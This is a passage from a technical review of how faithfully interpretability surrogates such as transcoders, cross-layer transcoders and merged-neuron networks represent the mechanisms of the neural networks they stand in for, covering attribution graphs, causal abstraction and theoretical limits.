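where μ is the surrogate, x runs over the dataset and v over the output neurons. Oₓ(v) is the value of v in the original network on input x, and Oₓᵘ(v) is its value in the surrogate. Structural unfaithfulness applies the same comparison to every layer after the input:

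S(μ) = Σₓ Σₗ Σ_C Σ_{v in C} (Oₓ(v) − Oₓᵘ(C))²

Here l runs over the layers and C over the groups in a layer, and each output neuron is its own group. The formula compares every original neuron with the merged neuron that replaced its group. In the example above, with an input of 1, input-output unfaithfulness is 0 and structural unfaithfulness is (2 − 3)² + (4 − 3)² = 2. To explain a single case, researchers give more weight to inputs near it, using the same exponential formula as LIME.

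Iterative Layer-by-Layer Compression (ILLC) recalculates the activations after merging each layer. SpArX groups the neurons of every layer by their activations in the original network, but merging the first layer slightly changes the inputs to the second, and the errors build up with depth. ILLC merges the first layer, runs the data through the merged version, and uses the resulting activations to group the neurons of the second layer. It repeats this for each later layer.

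Kim and Lee compared the two procedures on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases, at a compression rate of 80%. For networks with 100 neurons per layer, the results over the whole dataset were:

| Hidden layers | Input-output unfaithfulness: SpArX | Input-output unfaithfulness: ILLC | Structural unfaithfulness: SpArX | Structural unfaithfulness: ILLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1811 | 0.1666 | 1.4727 | 1.3671 |
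| 10 | 0.0337 | 0.0137 | 0.8394 | 0.7825 |
| 20 | 0.0131 | 0.0104 | 0.4342 | 0.4084 |

With ten layers, ILLC reduced input-output unfaithfulness by 59% but structural unfaithfulness by only 7%. In the explanations of single cases for the 20-layer network, input-output unfaithfulness fell from 0.0172 to 0.0152, while structural unfaithfulness rose slightly, from 0.5459 to 0.5517. A better match at the output therefore doesn't guarantee a better match inside, even when a surrogate has the same layers as its target.

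Structural unfaithfulness compares only activations, so it also doesn't directly measure how well merging preserves connections. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (2025), scored how much each neuron and each connection influenced the output, before and after SpArX merged the neurons. The neuron scores kept much the same ranking, with correlations above 0.7 on all four datasets and usually above 0.9. However, on three of the datasets, only about half of the ten top-scoring inputs and neurons stayed in the top ten at the highest level of merging. Merging preserved the connection scores less well, and Peacock and colleagues concluded that it does not preserve them reliably. They had to use smaller networks for the connection scores, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

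Merging is also hard to extend to language models. A transformer's residual stream is built from skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow, and Kim and Lee leave such connections to future work. Merged neurons in a language model would also probably be no easier to interpret than the originals.

### Transcoders

A transcoder stands in for an MLP layer, and its units are called features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it with two equations:

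z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation, the encoder, calculates z, the list of feature activations, from x, the vector that enters the MLP layer. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive activation. The second equation, the decoder, estimates the layer's output from the activations. W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants.

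Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, that determines which inputs activate it. It also has a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, that it scales by its activation and adds to the output.

Researchers run the target model on a large amount of text, record what enters and leaves the MLP layer, and adjust the transcoder to reduce the loss

L(x) = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the layer's real output and the transcoder's estimate. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations, which favors using few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. The target's weights stay fixed during training.

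A transcoder has many more features than the vectors it works on have dimensions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a transcoder with 163,840 features for each layer of the Qwen-3 language models it studies. The extra features reduce the need to pack several concepts into one feature. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model. They found an interpretable pattern in 41, were unsure about eight, and could not interpret one.

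A transcoder takes the place of an MLP layer in the network and is trained to produce the same output from the same input, using few features. The loss doesn't compare those features with the neurons inside the layer, so the transcoder can compute the output in a different way than the layer does. In that sense, a transcoder is itself a kind of black-box surrogate for the layer.

### Why transcoders make influence easier to trace

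Before transcoders, researchers mostly found features with sparse autoencoders, which have the same two equations but are trained to rebuild their own input. A sparse autoencoder expresses the vector at one point in the network as a sum of a few features. This describes what the network represents at that point, but not how the next MLP layer changes that vector.

Suppose a feature before an MLP layer responds to Polish surnames, and a researcher wants to know how it affects a feature after the layer. With sparse autoencoders, the effect passes through the layer's original neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues write it as

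z · (∂z′/∂y) · (∂y/∂z)

where z is the earlier feature's activation, z′ is the later feature's activation and y is the output of the MLP layer. The last factor, which measures how much y changes when z changes slightly, depends on the rest of the input. A neuron with a ReLU shows why. If its incoming sum is −1, raising the sum by 0.5 has no effect, because the neuron stays at zero. If the sum is 1, the neuron passes on the full 0.5. A result for one sentence therefore doesn't show whether the Polish surname feature would have the same effect in another, or whether English surnames would activate the later feature too.

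With transcoders, the features themselves do the work of the MLP layer, so there are no neurons in between. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder vector of the earlier feature and eⱼ is the encoder vector of the later one. If dᵢ is (1, 2) and eⱼ is (3, −1), their product is 3 − 2 = 1. An activation of 4 then contributes 4 to the later feature. Only the activation changes from text to text, while the product in brackets depends on the weights alone.

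The same idea lets researchers find which words activate a feature without running any text through the model. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the feature's encoder vector by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

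A fixed weight between two features in the surrogate may never matter in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found many strong connections between apparently unrelated features. All features share the residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights linked features that were never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore mostly study connections on one prompt at a time.

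### From one layer to many

The transcoders described so far are per-layer, meaning that each feature writes only to the output of its own layer. This creates long chains of features when a model strengthens the same information in several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens such chains by letting a feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Its features at layer ℓ have the activations

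aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

where xˡ is the residual stream at that layer. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷˡ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) aᵏ, for k = 1 to ℓ

A feature thus has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Researchers train all the layers together. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between ŷˡ and the real MLP output, added up over the layers. The sparsity penalty is

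λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

added up over all features, where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting the active features than the penalty in the simple transcoder does.

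Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, an average of 88 features active at each token (its L0), and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, scaled by the size of the outputs. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235, and an error of about 21.7%. Training takes a lot of compute, partly because CLTs have many decoder vectors. For the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, they estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip.

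On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT reduced the chain of repeated features to features in layer 1. On another prompt about capitals, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

The shorter paths are easier to read, but they take the surrogate further from the target's structure. Even if the target strengthens "Copenhagen" layer by layer, with each layer responding to the one before, the CLT shows a single early feature writing to all of those layers at once. On the same prompt, the per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the CLT's graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if these features reinforce each other in the target too, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful there.

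### The replacement model

Researchers build a surrogate of the whole language model by replacing all its MLP layers with transcoders. In this replacement model, the transcoders add their estimate to the residual stream wherever an MLP layer would have added its output, and everything else uses the target's weights.

With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the target's on only 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took the prompts from a public text collection, using only places where the target predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%. This excluded easy tokens, on which the two models would probably have agreed more often. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

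An average reconstruction error of 11.5% can change half of the predictions because errors accumulate. The CLT learned from the target's own internal states, but in the replacement model, a small error in an early layer changes the residual stream that later layers receive. The later features then work on inputs unlike those in their training and add errors of their own. Attention may also move different information between tokens.

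### Exact agreement on one prompt

A surrogate that predicts a different token half the time is a poor guide to why the target predicted its token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, a version of the surrogate corrected for a single prompt. They run the target on the prompt and record the output of every MLP layer, the attention patterns, and the normalisation denominators.

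An attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much information each token receives from each earlier one. The denominators come from normalisation, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before passing it to a layer. The local replacement model doesn't recalculate either of these, but uses the recorded values. At every layer and token, it also adds an error term

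eˡ = yˡ − ŷˡ

where yˡ is the MLP layer's recorded output and ŷˡ is the transcoders' estimate. The corrected output is ŷˡ + eˡ, which is always yˡ. Each layer therefore receives exactly what it received in the target, and the final probabilities are identical.

The error terms would produce this agreement for any transcoder, so it is not evidence that the surrogate is faithful. Suppose one number in an MLP layer's output is 10 and a good transcoder estimates it as 7. The error term is 3, which brings the total to 10. A useless transcoder that always returns 0 gets an error term of 10, so its total is also 10.

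The two transcoders give different totals only when something changes. If a researcher alters an earlier state so that the layer's real output rises to 14, the error terms stay the same because they belong to the original prompt. If the good transcoder's estimate rises to 12, its total is 15, close to the real 14, while the useless transcoder's total stays at 10. Ameisen and colleagues warn that exact agreement does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it further away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise contrasts the exact match on one prompt with the match of only about 50% without corrections.

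LIME is also local, but its surrogate has to match the model on thousands of altered texts. The local replacement model fits perfectly because it includes a correction calculated for the one text it explains.

### From the local model to an attribution graph

Freezing the attention patterns and denominators lets researchers calculate exactly how much one feature contributes to another. The only operations left between two features are multiplication by constants and addition, so a feature's value before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

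An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. It has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · Σ dₛ(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) eₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ(ℓ) is the decoder vector it uses to write to layer ℓ, and eₜ is the target feature's encoder vector. The sum runs over the layers from the source's own up to the last one before the target feature. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, the table of how much each number in the residual stream at the target feature's position changes when each number at the source's position is nudged slightly. Researchers calculate it with the attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs held fixed, so that it covers only direct routes and leaves out routes through other features.

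For two features at different tokens, the direct routes run through attention heads. Suppose one head gives the source's token an attention weight of 0.4, and its fixed matrix maps the source's decoder vector to a vector whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is 1.5. This route contributes 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. If a second head contributes 0.5, the total is 1.1, and a source activation of 2 gives an edge weight of 2 × 1.1 = 2.2.

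Software starts at a target feature, puts that feature's encoder vector into the residual stream, and runs the calculation backwards through the model. One backward pass gives every edge that leads into the feature, so the software doesn't need to list the routes one by one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a graph limited to the 7,500 most influential features took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters.

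The full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale those leading into each node to add up to 1. If feature F then supplies half of G's input, and G supplies 40% of the output's, the path from F through G counts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Adding up paths of every length gives each node's total influence:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is now the table of scaled edges and I is the identity matrix. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

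In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". The researchers still had to simplify this graph by hand. They combined three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts into one box, because only the word's first letter mattered here.

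"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the frozen attention patterns hide. The problem is worse when a prediction depends mostly on attention. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because it attends to the earlier "Sally", which followed "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but cannot show why the model attended to it.

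Error terms also leave gaps in the graph, because an error node has edges leading out but none leading in, so any path traced back to it stops there. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", whose next word is "telephone", the CLT's graph had a replacement score of 0.61, meaning that 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt through features and the rest came from error nodes. The score for per-layer transcoders was 0.37. When a user sent Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from, even though the local replacement model reproduced the refusal exactly.

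### What the surrogate copies and what it learns

Most of a replacement model is the target itself:

| Part | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the layers | copied | copied |
| Residual stream | copied | copied |
| What attention heads move between tokens | calculated with the target's weights | calculated with the target's weights |
| Attention patterns | calculated with the target's weights | frozen at the target's values for the prompt |
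| Normalisation denominators | calculated afresh | frozen at the target's values for the prompt |
| MLP layers | replaced by learned features | replaced by learned features and error terms |

By Oh and Jin's argument, finding the copied parts in the surrogate is not a discovery. The learned part, including the features and the weights between them, needs evidence. Those weights combine the target's attention with encoder and decoder vectors that exist only in the surrogate.

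Training constrains a CLT's features more tightly than a black-box surrogate, because the features have to reproduce the output of every MLP layer, not only the final prediction. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this constraint and varied training text make the features more likely to follow the target's mechanism. But they point out that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training text could have learned a different function and fail out of distribution. They therefore treat each graph as a set of hypotheses, which they test by changing features inside the target. Programs decompiled from a small transformer's weights can be simpler to test, because researchers can run them on unfamiliar inputs without error terms.

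## What theory says about inferring a mechanism from matching behaviour

Testing an attribution graph by changing features inside the target narrows the possible explanations, but theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has found that a wrong explanation can pass such tests too.

### Why outputs do not identify a mechanism

The argument against relying on outputs has three premises:

1. Prediction fidelity depends only on the outputs of the target and the surrogate.
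2. Two different mechanisms can give the same output for every input.
3. If two mechanisms always give the same outputs, any score that depends only on outputs is the same for both.

Even a perfect score therefore does not show which mechanism the target uses. The first premise is true by definition and the third is a matter of logic, so only the second needs evidence, and the sorting programs already provide it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a smaller example. The task is to decide, given two pairs of shapes, whether the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. One circuit checks each pair and compares the two results. Another checks the first pair but does not use the result, and computes the answer from all four shapes in a single step. If each shape is one of two kinds, there are 16 possible inputs, and the circuits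 give the same answer for all of them.

A good match in behaviour still rules out every mechanism that would have given different outputs on the tested inputs. Geiger and colleagues also mention mathematical results showing that an agent that behaves in certain ways must contain some structure that makes the behaviour possible. But these results don't limit how complicated the mapping between that structure and the agent's internal states can be, so a researcher can't use them to work out what to look for inside a particular network.

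### Matching a network one step at a time

Architecture-mirroring surrogates have to match more than the target's final output, which Olah argues limits how far their mechanism can diverge from the target's. A transcoder starts from the target's real residual stream and has to predict the real MLP output in a single nonlinear step. In a 20-layer model, 20 transcoders, one per layer, have to reproduce 20 recorded outputs, so computing the answer differently from the target would usually cause an error at some layer. A black-box surrogate doesn't have these intermediate constraints and can compute the answer from the prompt in any way.

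Per-layer transcoders meet this condition during training. Surrogates with merged neurons, such as those SpArX produces, keep the order of the layers but don't have to reproduce the original activations. LIME and distilled rule sets have no intermediate results to match.

Cross-layer transcoders relax the condition, because a feature at layer 1 may supply part of the output of layer 10. If the target computes an intermediate result in layer 1 and turns it into an answer in layer 10, the transcoder can compute both directly from the input to layer 1. A transcoder trained on a small Boolean network did this. Such a transcoder matches every output it has to, but its diagram has no arrow from the intermediate result to the answer.

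Even when a transcoder replaces only a single layer, it can match the layer's outputs on the training text but compute them differently. Suppose two numbers entering the layer, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in that text. If the layer outputs x₁ and the transcoder outputs x₂, the transcoder's error is zero until an unusual input or an intervention changes one number without the other. Olah suggests comparing Jacobians, which would expose this difference because nudging x₁ changes only the layer's output and nudging x₂ changes only the transcoder's, even where the outputs agree. Comparing weights directly would be less informative, because neurons can be reordered or rescaled without changing what the layer computes.

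Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder's features are a valid description of a vector if they are readable and account for it, even if they are awkward for studying what happens next. But a transcoder can be just as readable and accurate and still be wrong about the computation.

### Causal abstraction

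Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network carries out a simpler algorithm. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact abstraction of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. "Run" means computing all the values that follow from the inputs and the intervention. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates first and intervenes on the algorithm. The two have to agree.

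A simplified version of a network from Geiger and colleagues shows how to check this. It does the shapes task with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two neurons are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, and the last two are both zero exactly when the second pair matches. The rest of the network outputs True if the first two neurons have the same sum as the last two. B₁ and B₂ are the algorithm's results for the two pairs.

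Take the base input 1, 1, 1, 0. The neurons hold 0, 0, 1, 0, so B₁ is "match", B₂ is "no match" and the output is False. On the source input 0, 1, 0, 0, the first two neurons hold 0 and 1. Copying these into the base run gives 0, 1, 1, 0. Both sums are now 1, and the network outputs True. In the algorithm, the same swap sets B₁ to "no match", which also gives True.

The circuit that never uses its first result fails this interchange-intervention test, because overwriting that result leaves the answer at False. A more permissive translation lets it pass. The circuit stores the first result and the final answer, which together determine whether the second pair matches, so a researcher can read both B₁ and B₂ off the circuit. But to change B₁ alone, the researcher has to replace two of the circuit's functions instead of overwriting one value. Whether the circuit counts as carrying out the algorithm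 therefore depends on which translations and interventions the researcher allows.

Real networks rarely pass every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes interpretability research on large models as a search for approximate abstractions, with interchange intervention accuracy measuring how close they are. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, researchers need a constructive abstraction, which assigns each variable a separate group of the network's parts.

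Those parts are usually not single neurons. Suppose one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q. Neither holds p alone, but half their sum equals p. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the two values, so a researcher can swap p without changing q. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls such a swap a distributed interchange intervention. For a network trained on the shapes task, researchers found no way to assign the variables to groups of neurons, but Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation revealed them.

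Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by training it until swaps in the network produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. This therefore optimises the same kind of agreement that researchers later report as evidence, just as a transcoder's training optimises its fit.

### Many explanations for one network

If several incompatible explanations pass the same test, we can't tell from the test which one is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. They call a method "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics, if it leaves only one explanation.

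One of the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried to find out which of the many ways to compute XOR the network used. One way is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A".

They first searched for circuits, meaning subsets of the network that give the right answers without the rest, and then assigned a logic gate to each neuron. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent gate assignments each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They then started instead from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that held the intermediate results. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

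The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though adding gates beyond the fourth made no significant difference.

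These totals overstate the disagreement in one respect, because they count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. The networks are also tiny, and a language model that does thousands of tasks with the same weights may allow fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models could differ, but argue that someone would have to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

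Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities. For researchers who do want a unique explanation, choosing the simplest one isn't enough, because simplicity did not single one out in these experiments. Stricter tests might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving any part out.

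Sun and Toneva avoid the problem by testing whether two models share an explanation, without identifying the explanation itself. They tried this on a task in which a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes solve the task one way and GPT-2 models another. Sun and Toneva's similarity score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This approach could show that a surrogate and its target work alike, but someone would still have to interpret one of them.

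### When any algorithm fits any network

The permissive translation of the shapes circuit is a mild case of a general problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that use values which real inputs can produce. It assumes that:

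- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- every output can be reached from some state of each layer;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit;
- the network solves the task.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Roughly, if a hidden state identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and compute the values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can select a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The test then reveals little about the network, because the map is doing the computation.

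Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks, and found high scores even where the last assumption fails. On the shapes task, untrained networks reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy. On the task with John and Mary, untrained Pythia models of every size tested reached nearly 100%, although they could not do the task. The largest, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect scores throughout training.

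The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised this problem, arguing that if computation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Later philosophers tried to avoid this conclusion by requiring the object's parts to have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues see the new theorem as a stronger version of the argument because it holds even under that requirement.

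The most obvious reply is to restrict the maps. When only rotations were allowed, accuracy on the John and Mary task stayed low early in training and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Restricting the maps to rotations relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is reason to believe the hypothesis, but know of no principled way to choose a map otherwise.

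Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained the powerful map on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with another set. A map that captured how the model distinguishes the two people should also have worked on the new names.

Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, every network that solves a task carries out every algorithm for it, but they deny that all of these facts are explanatory. Their central point is that a good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child solves the shapes task by comparing pairs, we can expect the child to manage arrows pointing up and down as well. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because it has too little to do with how the system handles new inputs.

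### Parasite features

Linear maps can also make a model appear to follow a rule it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a false rule of English, that "is" follows a masculine subject and "are" follows a feminine one. A language model doesn't follow this rule, but one direction in its internal states may separate "man" from "woman", and another may control whether it prefers "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two into one apparent feature. Swapping that feature then uses the subject's gender from the first direction to shift the state along the second, so the verb changes as it would if the model followed the rule.

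Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that one exists whenever the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough relative to the push needed along the second. They also proved a version for rotations alone, under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1b, they found such a map for the false rule about gender.

A more worrying case involves a rule that researchers had considered plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry as a variable, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers had failed to find this variable using rotations. With a slightly more flexible linear map, they could find it, and swapping its value changed the answers as predicted.

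But the model's accuracy hardly depended on the feature. It fell only from 99.1% to 98.8% when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and another at right angles to it added or subtracted ten. In a genuine case, where the subject's number controlled the verb, the directions were not at right angles, and each group of prompts already lay in the region that produced its own verb form. Sutter and colleagues add that models can compensate for missing parts, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof.

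A replacement model leaves less room for such illusions between layers because its residual stream has the same axes as the target's. Researchers can therefore compare the two streams number by number without training a map. Within a layer, the two models have no such fixed correspondence. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a sparse autoencoder could merge a direction that only separates inputs and one that steers outputs into one feature, and a transcoder could presumably do the same. Changing that feature in the target would then have the expected effect, even though the target never connects the two directions.

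### Philosophical accounts of faithfulness

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they wrote programs to simulate human thought. Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), called a program weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same algorithm. Since nobody could observe the brain's algorithm directly, he looked for indirect evidence, such as whether people take longer on problems that the program needs more steps to solve. LIME and distilled rules aim at weak equivalence, while transcoder diagrams are useful as explanations only if they come close to strong equivalence.

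David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) set a related standard for models in neuroscience. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism behind it, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. A LIME coefficient fails this standard as an account of the network's interior, because it corresponds to a word in the prompt. The layer outputs of a replacement model meet the first requirement. Its individual features meet that requirement only if the target has something that corresponds to them, which copying the target's layout doesn't guarantee.

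Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the idea to neural networks. They argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over its learned representations, and that an outside explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this internal one.

Matching a network's activations at each layer is not enough to infer its mechanism, because a local replacement model's error terms guarantee such a match on the prompt it was built for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the causal structure to match at each stage, which rules out explanations that match only in this way. The results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that even if a network contains one true explanation, current tests may be unable to single it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on its purpose, since someone certifying a safety-critical system needs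 more precision than someone who only wants to steer a model roughly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares replacement models with model organisms, such as the mice and flies that biologists study in place of other animals. In both cases, researchers experiment on a manageable substitute and assume that it resembles the original closely enough. Biologists took about a century to spell out when this assumption is reasonable, and Šekrst and Geld complain that interpretability researchers have adopted the practice without examining it.

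The comparison is fair to graphs that nobody has checked against the target. But researchers can change a transcoder's feature inside the original language model and see how that model responds. Šekrst and Geld accept that this check is partly independent of the surrogate, since a surrogate that misdescribed the target would tend to predict effects that don't appear. They still think the check only reduces the problem, because the researchers are changing features that belong to the transcoder. Parasite features support this reservation.

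### Is faithfulness more than correct prediction?

Researchers who work with transcoders disagree about whether faithfulness matters apart from prediction. On one view, an unfaithful diagram is a problem only if it leads people to expect the wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers who hold this view would show that a surrogate is unfaithful by finding an input where its output differs from the target's. An advantage of this test is that people can use it without agreeing on what a mechanism is.

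The opposing view is that two models can agree on every input, however unfamiliar, and still work differently. For example, one model might multiply 4 by 13 by adding 13 four times, while another adds 4 × 3 to 4 × 10. If both methods work for all numbers, no multiplication problem will distinguish them. A diagram of the first method would correctly predict all the second model's answers but misdescribe how it computes them.

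The opposing view is correct about what "faithfulness" means, since the three premises apply to unfamiliar inputs as much as to familiar ones. Good prediction isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness either. A replacement model could follow the right steps and still give wrong answers because small errors build up from layer to layer.

The practical disagreement is smaller, because people also want to predict what happens when someone changes the model. Suppose an engineer edits both multiplying models so that they treat 4 × 3 as 13. The model that adds 4 × 3 to 4 × 10 now outputs 53, while the one that adds 13 four times still outputs 52. Someone with the wrong diagram would have predicted every answer correctly before the edit but would get this one wrong.

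## Experiments in which the true mechanism is known

When researchers already know how a target model works, they can check a surrogate's steps against it directly. Some write the target's weights by hand. Others train a language model whose neurons are designed to be interpretable, or plant a rule in an existing model and test whether a surrogate recovers it. These known mechanisms are simpler than the ones behind the behaviour people usually want explained, but they let researchers say for certain that a particular explanation is wrong.

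### A transcoder that memorised one input

Olah used a target that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so the output is 0.4. The target needs two neurons for each number, one for positive and one for negative values, and no number affects any other. In the training data, each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the target's neurons.

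Olah then mixed in many copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The target has no special treatment for p. But when copies of p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature devoted to it, which Olah calls a datapoint feature:

p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the input, and λ and b are learned constants.

For example, with λ = 1 and b = 2, the sum at p is 3, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, and the feature correctly outputs 1, 1, 1 for the first three numbers. If the first number drops by 0.1, the sum falls to 2.9 and the feature outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. But the target outputs 0.9, 1, 1, because only the first number changed.

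The transcoder still had features for the first three numbers, but their encoder vectors had shifted so that p no longer activated them. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃) would return 1 for the input (1, 0, 0) and 0 for p. It would return 0.4 for (1, 1, 0), where the target's first output is 1, but such errors add little to the training loss if the training data rarely contains that kind of input.

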